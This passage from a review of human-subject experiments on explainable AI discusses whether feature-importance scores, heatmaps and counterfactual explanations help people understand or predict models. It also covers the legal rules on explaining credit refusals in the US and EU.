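Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tried to remove this difference. They gave 64 students in technical subjects a table of counterfactuals for a model with five inputs, labeled A to E so that participants couldn't guess from experience which ones should matter. Only A, B and C affected the output. For 30 minutes, every participant could choose among ten cases and request new sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked.

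The sliders controlled how readily the search altered each input, and could exclude an input altogether, but did not change the inputs directly. One group had fixed settings, a second got random settings from the system, and a third set the sliders themselves. Afterwards, participants identified the inputs that mattered, predicted outputs for new cases, and chose the change most likely to reverse an output.

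| | Fixed settings | Random settings | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

People who could adjust the settings with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but did not show detectably better understanding when tested. They also felt more frustrated and less sure that they understood the algorithm. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that using the sliders took effort and left people with less attention for the model. They recommend guiding users towards informative tests.

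All three groups could request unlimited sets of counterfactuals, but they did not necessarily see the same ones. The model was simple, the groups were small, and scores were high in all of them, so the experiment cannot rule out a benefit with a harder model. It also provides little evidence about ordinary what-if controls, where a user changes an input and sees the new output at once.

### What readers add

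A reader can fully understand a displayed explanation and still draw conclusions that it does not support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a disease. For each kind, they marked two statements "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other.

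One explanation was a bar chart of how much the model relied on each feature overall. Participants could judge one statement from the chart, and 68% did so correctly. They could not judge a second statement, that increasing someone's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk, because the chart did not show whether each feature raised or lowered risk. Most participants still answered "true" or "false", and they were more confident than those who recognised that the chart did not contain the answer.

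The counterfactual explanation was a sentence of the form "had your glucose been 150 and your body mass index 30, the model would have predicted low risk". Only 53% of participants correctly judged the statement that this explanation could settle. 39% recognised that it did not reveal how important the two features were, significantly more than for the bar chart, but most people still read importance into it. Across the experiment, "cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average.

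Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations people find easy to understand can also be the most misleading. Their experiment cannot show whether format caused this, because it always presented feature importance as a bar chart and counterfactuals as a sentence. The statements also differed between explanations, and some may have been more tempting than others. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes showing a second explanation chosen to correct the likely misreading of the first. For example, the applicant's bar chart could come with a sentence about what would have got her the loan.

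### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The explanations most people are likely to receive are legal notices. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a US lender that refuses a consumer's application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender normally has 30 days to send this notice. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough, and the rule makes no exception for complex models.

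According to the official commentary on the rule, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons can also be very short. For example, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. If the lender used a credit score in the decision, the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires it to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four, in order of importance.

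The commentary accepts several ways to choose the reasons. A lender can look for the features on which the applicant earned the fewest points relative to the average for all applicants. Alternatively, it can compare her with applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark. Suppose this second group has an average income of 33,000 euros, an average debt of 6,000 and 3 years in the job, which gives exactly 60 points. The bank in the running example would then get these results:

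| Compared with | Income | Debt | Years in job | First two reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −20 | −6 | −12 | Income, length of employment |
| Applicants who just passed | −6 | −12 | −4 | Debt, income |

These differences are SHAP scores computed with two different baselines. Both methods are lawful, yet debt comes last in one list and first in the other. An applicant who is given only the reasons "income" and "length of employment" cannot tell that a different baseline would have put debt first.

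With a more complex model, a lender can compute SHAP scores against either group, keep the features that counted against the applicant, and translate those with the largest scores into standard phrases. It may first have to combine related features, because five measures of debt may each have a small score even though their total is the largest. The commentary also accepts other methods if they produce results substantially similar to those of the two it describes. Similarity is hard to establish when features interact or when different methods rank them differently.

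Regulation B calls for something close to a feature-importance explanation without the scores. The lender does not have to say what would have led to approval. An applicant denied for "length of employment" may decide to stay in her job without knowing how long she would need to stay, or that paying off some of her debt would also work.

### European rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment, and she wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had produced the assessment.

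The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

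That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. The sentence about an income of 41,000 euros would fit it better than a list of principal reasons. But the court offered it as an example and did not require counterfactuals. People are entitled to learn how the system used their data, so a single counterfactual that mentions only income may not always be enough.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

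Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a further right for people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. They can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article also covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

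Article 86 mentions neither feature-importance nor counterfactual explanations. A feature-importance explanation could help identify the main elements of the decision, but neither kind shows the system's role, such as whether a loan officer reviewed the score or could overrule it. The bank would have to describe that separately.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Article 86 depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so postponing those rules could also delay the right to an explanation in practice.

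## Whether feature importance helps people predict a model

Someone can read a chart of feature-importance scores correctly and still not know what the model will do with the next case. Forward simulation tests whether people can predict this. Some experiments have found that explanations greatly improve people's predictions, and others have found no improvement. Experiments with real models are hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly how accurate the explanations were, and people can often guess an answer from what they already know about the subject. Baer and colleagues used simulated curves in their experiment to avoid both problems.

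### Heatmaps of known accuracy

Each curve had 200 points and rose and fell at random. Baer and colleagues then added a peak or valley, 30 points wide, at a random place, and this shape determined the curve's class. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not see which one mattered without the heatmap. The heatmap marked the place, but either shape could appear anywhere, so participants had to notice whether the highlighted part was a peak or a valley to identify the class.

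The researchers knew exactly which stretch mattered, so they could make the heatmaps wrong by a chosen amount. One group of participants saw the correct stretch highlighted. For the other three groups, the highlighting was shifted to one side and overlapped the correct stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. Participants predicted the class of 20 practice curves, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then of 20 test curves without feedback.

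| Heatmap accuracy | Participants | Average correct predictions | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People would be right 50% of the time by guessing. Lowering the heatmaps' accuracy from 100% to 70% reduced people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Lowering the heatmaps' accuracy further to 55% made little difference, and the data rule out an additional loss of 10 points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2.

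Participants were more divided than these averages show. With fully accurate heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people predicted the AI correctly on at least 16 of the 20 test curves, which someone guessing would do less than 1% of the time, but many of the others stayed near chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% accurate, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

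Only 12 of these 23 could name the rule. Seventeen people named it in the group with 85% accurate heatmaps, and 14 in the group with perfect heatmaps. But only 8 of the 17 got at least 16 predictions right, compared with 12 of the 14. Perhaps a small error leaves the rule easy enough to discover but makes it harder to apply, while a larger error hides the rule. The groups are too small to be sure, and a brief answer such as "peaks" could count as correct without showing much understanding.

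### What faithfulness metrics miss

Researchers usually use faithfulness metrics rather than experiments on people to compare feature-importance methods. A common metric measures how much the model's output changes when researchers remove the features that an explanation ranks highest. They treat higher scores as progress because they assume that more faithful explanations help users more. In the curve experiment, raising the heatmaps' accuracy from 55% to 70% would have looked like progress but helped almost nobody, while raising it from 70% to 100% would have helped a good deal. It is unclear where methods like LIME and SHAP would fall on this scale, because different metrics can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

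More than half of the people with perfect heatmaps still got fewer than 16 predictions right. When asked for the AI's rule, six of them described only the highlighting, not the curve. They may not have realised that the colours only showed them where to look.

Baer and colleagues' synthetic task leaves several questions open. They moved a single highlighted block, whereas a real method might scatter its errors or favour the wrong feature every time. A doctor or engineer might also recognise a misplaced heatmap and correct for it. The simulated AI never made mistakes, so the experiment cannot show whether accurate heatmaps help people notice that a model relies on a spurious feature. Because every participant saw a heatmap, the near-chance results could mean that poor heatmaps misled people or that the heatmaps contained too little information.

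### Earlier experiments with trained models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested showing people the model itself instead of a post hoc explanation. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants worked with a model that estimated New York apartment prices. Some saw its formula, while others saw only its outputs. One version of the formula had two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and the other had eight. Both versions gave the same rounded prices for ordinary apartments.

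In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's prices best. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula. Both formulas were complete and accurate, but only the short one was easy to use.

When participants estimated an apartment's price themselves, those who had seen a formula also corrected one of the model's mistakes less than those who had not. The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, because it added 350,000 dollars for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted participants from the strange layout. In the fourth experiment, a warning about the layout removed the difference. Participants without a formula had apparently assumed that the model would allow for the layout,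 so they misjudged the model even though their own price estimates were more sensible.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of post hoc explanation with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000, and another judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive. LIME raised the students' accuracy at predicting the income model's output by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20), but raised it by only 1 point for the film review model. The other four kinds did not clearly help with either model.

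One film review shows how LIME can fail on text. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME listed five words, each with a weight below 0.04, on top of a starting value of 0.91, which suggests that no word mattered much. But when the researchers replaced three of the five words, the model classified the review as negative. After seeing explanations of various kinds, participants predicted this change in only 7 of 13 attempts.

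There are also reasons to doubt the gain on the income data. Hase and Bansal made ten comparisons of this kind, and even if no explanation had any effect, at least one would produce a result this extreme about one time in eight. An explanation that combined LIME with three other methods raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Participants always predicted without explanations first, so practice could have improved their later scores, although it should then have improved them for the other methods too.

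Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided the practice problem by giving each method to different people. They recruited 1,150 online participants, who studied a classifier's outputs with heatmaps and then predicted its outputs for new images without them. There were three tasks:

- A classifier that was meant to tell huskies from wolves but actually relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
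- A classifier that distinguished kinds of leaves, which is difficult for people who are not experts.
- A classifier of everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. It had mislabeled half of the photographs in the test.

One group saw no heatmaps, and another saw heatmaps that marked visually striking areas whether or not the classifier used them. The table shows accuracy in the last of three rounds.

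| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Six feature-importance methods | 67.9–84.1% | 79.5–86.3% | 54.1–62.6% |

For huskies and wolves, every method helped people predict the model. Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, helped most, raising accuracy by 21 points. The gains were smaller for leaves, and no method helped consistently on ImageNet. About 30 people tested each method on each task, so small differences between methods mean little, but the differences between tasks are large.

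Colin and colleagues also found that none of the faithfulness metrics they examined predicted whether a method would help people. The heatmap's complexity was a better predictor of failure, and so was the difficulty of telling what the classifier had used within the highlighted area. That difficulty fits the curve experiment, where some people looked in the right place but never found the rule.

### How people reason from scores

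In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people use feature-importance scores. They asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's outputs, then tested 335 people online, each with one of three models. The models each used five features and predicted a person's income bracket, the type of forest on a piece of land, or the quality of a wine.

One group saw no explanations. Another saw signed scores, shown as bars pointing towards one answer or the other. A third saw unsigned scores, which showed how strongly each feature supported the model's answer but not which answer that was. Participants practised with feedback, and those who had seen explanations then took one test with explanations and one without.

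| | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw explanations | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| Unsigned scores, visible in the test | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Signed scores, visible in the test | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Unsigned scores, hidden in the test | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| Signed scores, hidden in the test | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |

People did best when they could see signed scores, but this is weak evidence that they understood the model. The students added up the bars, or looked for the longest ones, and chose the side with more, which someone who knew nothing about wine or forests could also do. The figure for forests may be so high because that model was explained with SHAP, whose scores account for the whole output, while the other two had LIME explanations, which are only approximate.

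Tests in which the scores are hidden give better evidence of what people have learned. *CoAX* reports that people trained with explanations outperformed people who had never seen any. However, of the six comparisons in its detailed results, only the one for unsigned scores on the wine data is statistically clear. Signed scores gave people an 11-point advantage on the income data, but neither kind of score gave any real advantage on the forest data. Only about one in seven participants were in the group without explanations, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate benefits.

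People given unsigned scores reasoned in several ways. Suppose the bank compares two loan applicants, one earning 30,000 euros and the other 50,000, with the average of 40,000. Both get an income bar of 20, but the first applicant's income supports refusal and the second's supports approval. The most successful participants worked out the direction of each bar from earlier cases, then added up the bars. Others looked at the features with the longest bars and tried to remember cases with similar values. A few looked for patterns in the bars alone, such as "if the income bar is longest, the answer is refusal". That rule fails here because both applicants have the same income bar.

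Between 22% and 35% of participants seem to have ignored the unsigned scores even when they could see them. They relied on a few features that had seemed important during practice, as people without explanations did. Many participants also switched to this strategy when signed scores were removed, though it was generally less accurate than adding up the influences they remembered.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues inferred these strategies from people's answers. They wrote a computer model of each strategy, with limits on memory, and found the one that best matched each participant. About 14% of participants best matched random guessing. The method is reasonable but uncertain, because for signed scores a small neural network matched people's answers better than the strategy models did, even after a penalty for the number of adjustable settings in each model.

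### Why changes are harder to predict

An applicant seeking recourse has to find a change that would reverse the bank's decision, which is a different task from predicting it. In a second experiment, reported in *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared the two tasks by testing 340 people on models that judged the quality of wine or whether a mushroom was edible.

One group of participants saw a list of weights, like those in the loan formula. A second group saw a decision tree, which is a chain of yes/no tests that ends in an answer, and a third saw a mixture of the two. Both kinds of explanation approximated the whole model and matched its output on 90% of the cases. Participants first predicted the model's output for 40 cases. For another 40, they had to change one feature to reverse the output.

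For wine, these changes succeeded in 43.6% of attempts with weights and 26.8% with trees. When people predicted the same model directly, accuracy was 74.8% for those who could see a tree and 72.3% for those who had learned the weights but could no longer see them.

The loan formula shows why finding a change that works is harder than predicting the bank's decision. To predict the decision, the applicant can estimate that 60 − 30 + 8 is well below 60. To find a change, she has to calculate that she is 22 points short, choose a feature, and divide the shortfall by its weight. For income, 22 ÷ 2 = 11, so she would need to earn 11,000 euros more. A small arithmetic error could easily make the change too small, though it would not affect her prediction.

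To predict a decision tree's output, a person follows a single path. To change the output, they have to reverse one of the tests and then follow the new path, which may contain more tests and end in the same answer. Many participants seem to have avoided this work by repeating a change they had made earlier. The researchers' computer model attributed about 43% of attempts with trees to this shortcut, which was the least successful strategy.

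The raw percentages probably exaggerate the difference between the tasks. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in direct prediction, but there is no such baseline when people must choose both a feature and an amount. The explanations also matched the model imperfectly, so a change that was just large enough according to the tree might not have altered the real model's prediction.

Hase and Bansal offer a fairer comparison, because their participants chose between two answers in both tasks. Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's output for 69.7% of unedited inputs and 63.1% of edited ones. LIME raised these figures by an estimated 5.7 and 5.3 points, though neither gain was statistically significant. Questions about changes may therefore be only slightly harder when someone else chooses the change, but finding a change that works seems much harder.

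Whether weights or trees worked better depended on the model. For mushrooms, people predicted the model correctly 78.7% of the time with trees and 65.6% with weights while the explanation was visible, perhaps because the features' effects were less regular and suited a series of tests. But trees were hard to remember. Accuracy fell to 63.9% for both mushrooms and wine when the tree was hidden, whereas hiding the weights made no clear difference. People who had seen the weights could often still predict the model by remembering roughly which features pushed the answer in each direction.

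This rough approach could work better than arithmetic. In simulations of participants judging wine, it was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 48.1% for approximate calculations with the weights. For mushrooms, arithmetic was right 62.7% of the time and the rough approach 52.8%. The researchers think the larger numbers in the wine data made mental calculation harder.

### What the successful tasks have in common

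Two of the positive results support each other. Hase and Bansal tested LIME on an income dataset and found a gain of 11.3 points. *CoAX* tested LIME on the same dataset, and people who had trained with signed scores were 11.3 points ahead after the scores were removed. The tests differed, so the exact match is a coincidence, but both gains are less likely to be due to chance than either one alone. People probably learn something about this kind of model from LIME.

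The income model, the two-feature price formula and the husky classifier all used features people could easily recognise and name. In the price formula, an extra bathroom always raised the estimate. People also have a fair idea of how education or age relates to income, so once they know that a feature matters, they can often guess whether it raises or lowers the prediction. The husky classifier, by contrast, relied on the background, which few people would have expected. The heatmap revealed this, and a person who noticed snow in the highlighted areas knew nearly the whole rule.

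Explanations helped less when people had to work out what mattered about a highlighted feature. In the curve experiment, they had to discover that the answer depended on the curve's shape. In the ImageNet task, a highlighted area could contain many possible clues. In film reviews, a word's effect can depend on the words around it, so a single score may be little help in predicting the model's output for an edited sentence.

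This pattern comes from comparing experiments that differed in many ways, so it needs a direct test. If it holds, feature importance will help people most with models that use a few familiar features whose effects are fairly regular. For many of these models, a provider could show people a short formula instead.

### Feeling able to predict a model

People often don't notice when an explanation hasn't helped them. In the curve experiment, 59% of participants felt they understood the AI when shown perfect heatmaps, and 40% and 37% still felt so with the two least accurate kinds.

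People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their performance only when the heatmaps were fully accurate (0.28 to 0.43). Even then, the correlation appeared mainly among people who predicted at least 16 curves correctly, and there was almost none among the rest. The groups were small, but this suggests that self-ratings are least informative for the people who most need help.

Hase and Bansal also found that explanations participants rated highly did not always help them predict the model. For film reviews, participants gave LIME the highest average rating, 4.8 out of 7, although it raised their accuracy by only 1 percentage point. On the income data, they rated the combined explanation 5.1, close to LIME's 5.4, but it barely improved their predictions.

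Testing people can make them more realistic about how well they understand a model. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave SHAP explanations of individual outputs to 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers. The participants used the explanations to form a picture of how the model behaved overall, but felt they understood it less well after the researchers tested their understanding. People are therefore likely to rate their understanding higher in a questionnaire straight after reading an explanation than they would after trying to use it.

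## Whether counterfactuals help people predict a model

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused her rather than approved her, and a counterfactual explanation addresses that contrast. Röber and colleagues trace this argument for counterfactual explanations to two 2019 reviews, Tim Miller's of social science research on explanation and Ruth Byrne's of research on human reasoning.

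Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) summarise the psychology behind counterfactual explanations in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*. People imagine alternatives to events without prompting, especially after a bad or unexpected outcome. They usually imagine changing something that was recent, unusual or under someone's control. According to one theory, these thoughts help people plan what to do next time.

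Other evidence is less encouraging. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) describe a study in which people reflecting on an imagined misfortune came up with twice as many causes as counterfactuals. Counterfactuals may take more effort because people must keep both the real event and the alternative in mind. People also rarely change continuous quantities, such as speed or time, when they imagine how an accident could have been avoided. Yet many counterfactual explanations involve changes to continuous quantities, such as income and debt.

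The argument also has a gap, because someone who thinks "if I had left earlier, I would have caught the train" already knows how trains work, while the applicant receives a counterfactual about a system she doesn't know. She may not be able to learn how the system works from it. Few researchers have checked. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any test on users.

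### Counterfactuals compared with causes

Warren and colleagues ran such a test with 127 people. An invented app judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving, based on their weight, their sex, the units of alcohol they had drunk, how long they had been drinking, and whether their stomach was full or empty. Participants judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also read a counterfactual, such as that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group read a cause ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a third read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

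| | Counterfactual | Cause | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both rounds | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (summed ratings) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (summed ratings) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

People who read counterfactuals predicted the app's answers better than people who saw only the answers, but only by about two more correct predictions in 40. Half of the drinkers were over the limit, so a participant who always gave the same answer would have scored 50%. The group that read causal explanations did not differ detectably from either of the other groups.

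People given counterfactual explanations were clearly more satisfied and trusted the app more than people given causal ones, although the two groups predicted the app's answers about equally well. Warren and colleagues suggest that the causal explanation disappointed people because it repeated a number they had already seen, while the counterfactual added one that would have changed the answer.

The type of feature also mattered. In the second round, people did better on questions about sex and stomach fullness than on questions about weight or drinking time. They had improved only on the first two, and the improvement did not depend on the kind of explanation. Warren and colleagues think the number of possible values may explain this, since sex had two values in the test materials and drinking time had 60. The weight at which someone crosses the limit also depends on the other four features,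 so a counterfactual about John's weight is little help with Mary, who drank more and had an empty stomach.

The same team found a clearer advantage in a follow-up with more than 330 participants. People predicted better with counterfactuals than with causes or no explanation (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*).

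### Single points and ranges

VanNostrand and colleagues showed 252 people loan applications that had been refused, along with counterfactuals that gave either specific values or ranges. Participants answered twelve questions about which change was most likely to get an application approved, whether a new application would succeed, and which feature of an approved application could most easily change the decision back to refusal.

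People who saw ranges answered an average of 9.2 of the 12 questions correctly, compared with 5.5 for people who saw single points. The second score is only a little better than guessing, which would get about 4.3 if a prediction counted as correct whenever it was on the right side of the decision.

The participants' descriptions of their reasoning help explain the gap. Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 judged a new application by how close it was to the point, which can easily give the wrong answer. Someone with 2 years in the job, an income of 39,000 euros and a debt of 9,000 is close to the loan applicant's counterfactual but scores 59, one less than needed. With an income of 60,000 and a debt of 20,000, the same person would be much further from the counterfactual but score 68.

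Of the 127 people who saw ranges, 59 said they checked whether each value fell inside its range. This method is more reliable, although a model may also approve applications with values outside the ranges.

The test suited range explanations well. The explanation stayed on the screen, so people could look up much of what they needed. For the questions about turning an approved application into a refused one, the researchers had moved one value close to the limit of its approved range, and only the range explanations showed that limit. The experiment is good evidence that people can use ranges to judge applications similar to the one explained. It did not test what people remembered about the model, and it had no comparison group without explanations.

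The researchers presented both kinds of counterfactual as tables, sentences or number lines. The format made no detectable difference to people's scores, but people answered the questions faster with number lines (6.0 minutes on average) than with sentences (8.2 minutes). Ranges in tables or sentences made people more confident in their predictions, but ranges on number lines did not.

People who felt they understood the explanations also tended to score higher, which is more encouraging than the results of many of the feature-importance experiments. However, ranges raised both people's sense of understanding and their scores, and the analysis seems to have pooled the two groups. Some of the link may therefore reflect the difference between the groups rather than people's ability to judge their own understanding.

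Some explanations recommended a lower income or a larger loan, and 69 of the 252 participants expressed confusion about why the model required particular values, even though they had been told to set their expectations aside. Real applicants would not get that instruction and might well dismiss a true statement about the model as a mistake.

### Predicting the model without the explanation in view

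Röber and colleagues removed the explanations before asking people to predict a model's output. They described Dutch houses to 236 people using ten features, such as living area and year of construction, and gave them a model that estimated each house's price. One group saw no explanations, a second saw SHAP scores, a third saw point counterfactuals, and a fourth saw interval counterfactuals, which give ranges. Both kinds of counterfactual showed changes to a house that would lower the model's estimate by 50,000 euros.

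In the first of three tasks, participants saw the house, the model's price and any explanation their group received, then estimated the true price. Compared with the group without explanations, the interval group made smaller errors, but the other two groups did not do detectably better.

In the second task, participants saw 20 new houses and estimated each one's true price and the price the model would give, without first seeing the model's price or an explanation. After each answer they saw both prices and any explanation their group received, so they could keep learning. No group was detectably better at either estimate.

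Röber and colleagues nevertheless conclude that intervals improve people's understanding of the model. They base this on the first task, in which people could do well by staying close to the model's price without knowing how the model reached it. They acknowledge that little of the benefit carried over to the second task.

Their claim that intervals are better than the other explanations is also too strong. Compared with the group without explanations, errors in the first task were lower by about 0.16 on a standardised scale with intervals, 0.12 with points and 0.10 with SHAP scores. Only the difference for intervals was statistically significant, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another.

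In the third task, participants chose for each of 30 houses whether to use the model's estimate or their own. The interval group chose the model more often than the group without explanations, but only when all ten features were visible. When the researchers hid three features, all groups relied on the model most of the time and at similar rates. Participants generally made larger errors when they used their own estimates, so the extra reliance may well have helped. But Röber and colleagues never varied the model's accuracy, so the study can't show whether people who saw intervals would also have followed a bad model.

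Ranges helped a great deal in the loan experiment, where people could consult them about a similar application, but made no detectable difference when people had to predict the model's price for a new house. The experiments differed in other ways too, since the loan model made a yes/no decision from four features and the house model estimated a price from ten. Still, the ranges most likely gave people information they could use right away but taught them little about the model.

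### Learning from a game

In other experiments, people act on counterfactuals and see the results. In the game from *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), players feed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model then makes the pack grow or shrink. In one version, the pack does better with more leaves of plant 2, up to five, but only if the player also picks one or two leaves of plant 4. Players can't rely on prior knowledge, because the aliens are invented. The game lasts 12 rounds, and after every second round some players see combinations of leaves that would have done better.

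Later experiments varied the counterfactuals. *For Better or Worse* (2023) also showed some players combinations that would have done worse. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl and colleagues compared the closest better combinations with "plausible" ones, which had to come from the model's training data. In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (2025), Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues adapted the game to compare DiCE with UFCE, which looks for the nearest workable change within limits the user sets.

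| Comparison | Players analysed | Plants in the rule | Game score | Naming the plants that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better combinations or no explanation, first experiment | 39 | 3 | Higher with counterfactuals | Better with counterfactuals |
| The same, second experiment | 43 | 2 | Higher with counterfactuals | No detectable difference |
| The same, 2023 experiment | 79 | 2 | Higher with counterfactuals | No detectable difference |
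| Closest or plausible combinations | 74 | 3 | Higher with closest | No detectable difference |
| UFCE, DiCE or no explanation | 70 | 3 | Highest with UFCE, then DiCE | Better with either method |

Counterfactuals that pointed to better choices raised game scores every time. But the score is a poor test of understanding, because a player can copy the suggested combination and do better in the next round without knowing why. Asking players which plants mattered is a better test, and the results of that test were mixed.

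In the first experiment, the game was so hard that no player without explanations had more than two aliens, the minimum, by the last round. When asked which of the five plants were relevant, players who saw counterfactuals sorted 3.0 correctly, compared with 1.9 for players without explanations. Random answers would average 2.5. In the second experiment, which used a simpler rule, players without explanations did about as well as those with them (3.0 and 3.2).

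The 2023 experiment found the same pattern. When asked which plants were relevant or irrelevant, players without explanations gave 6.7 correct answers out of 10, and players who saw better combinations gave 6.6. The first figure may be too high, because the researchers removed "I do not know" answers before comparing the groups, and players who had learned little may have chosen that answer more often.

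Players who saw only worse combinations did no better in the game than those who saw nothing, even though worse combinations also carry information about the rule. Perhaps many players were copying the better combinations instead of working out why they succeeded. *For Better or Worse* offers another explanation, that advice on doing better suits people who are trying to improve. Either way, a bank that tells a successful applicant what would have led to refusal may teach her less than it expects.

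Players who saw the closest combinations scored higher in the last two rounds than players who saw plausible ones. Kuhl and colleagues had predicted that the plausible combinations would teach players more, because those came from real training cases. The researchers suggest that small changes were easier to follow, and that newcomers to an alien world have no sense of what is plausible there. Again, the players with higher scores did not know the plants better. For the relevant plants, only the group that saw plausible combinations did detectably better than random answers.

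The experiment by Suffian and colleagues is harder to interpret. Of 101 participants, 86 finished and 70 remained in the analysis. The last round of exclusions, mostly for failing an attention check, removed 10 of the 36 people in the DiCE group but only 3 of 23 in the UFCE group and 3 of 27 in the group without explanations. The groups may therefore no longer have been comparable, which weakens the finding that UFCE beat DiCE. Players in the two explanation groups could also press a "Help" button for suggestions after a failed attempt. The group without explanations had no help, so its lower scores are unsurprising.

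Their better knowledge of the plants matches the result of the first experiment by Kuhl and colleagues, which also compared counterfactuals with no explanation under a three-plant rule. Counterfactuals may help people find the relevant features when trial and error would reveal few of them, but both experiments were small.

### Which changes people prefer

Most methods assume that the closest counterfactual is the best one to offer. Choudhury and colleagues asked people to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan and to choose between two changes that would win approval. One change was closer by a standard distance formula, and the other was closer by a formula in which the researchers had assigned each feature a fixed difficulty. In a pilot with 20 people, participants chose the change favored by the standard formula in 64% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

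People disagreed about which feature would be hardest to change, with one participant choosing education and another credit score. In the main study, the researchers therefore estimated how hard each of 41 people found it to change each feature, based on 25 choices the person made in a first session. In a second session, participants chose between the closest change by the standard formula and the closest change when features were weighted by these estimates. They preferred the personally weighted change 80% of the time.

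Weighting each change by how hard the applicant finds it could easily change the bank's advice. At bank A, raising her income to 41,000 euros had a distance of 1.10, and cutting her debt to about 2,700 euros had a distance of 1.47. If she finds reducing debt half as hard as raising income, the distance for debt falls to about 0.73, and reducing debt becomes the better suggestion.

Participants also had limits on the changes they would accept. One rejected any credit score target above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another ruled out raising their income by more than 20%, which would require a new job. Rounding the numbers did not affect participants' choices.

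The loans were hypothetical, and nobody had to carry out the changes. The study also measured people's preferences rather than their understanding. A bank could use personal weights to give an applicant advice she is more willing to follow, but she might be no better at predicting the bank's model.

### One case or the whole rule

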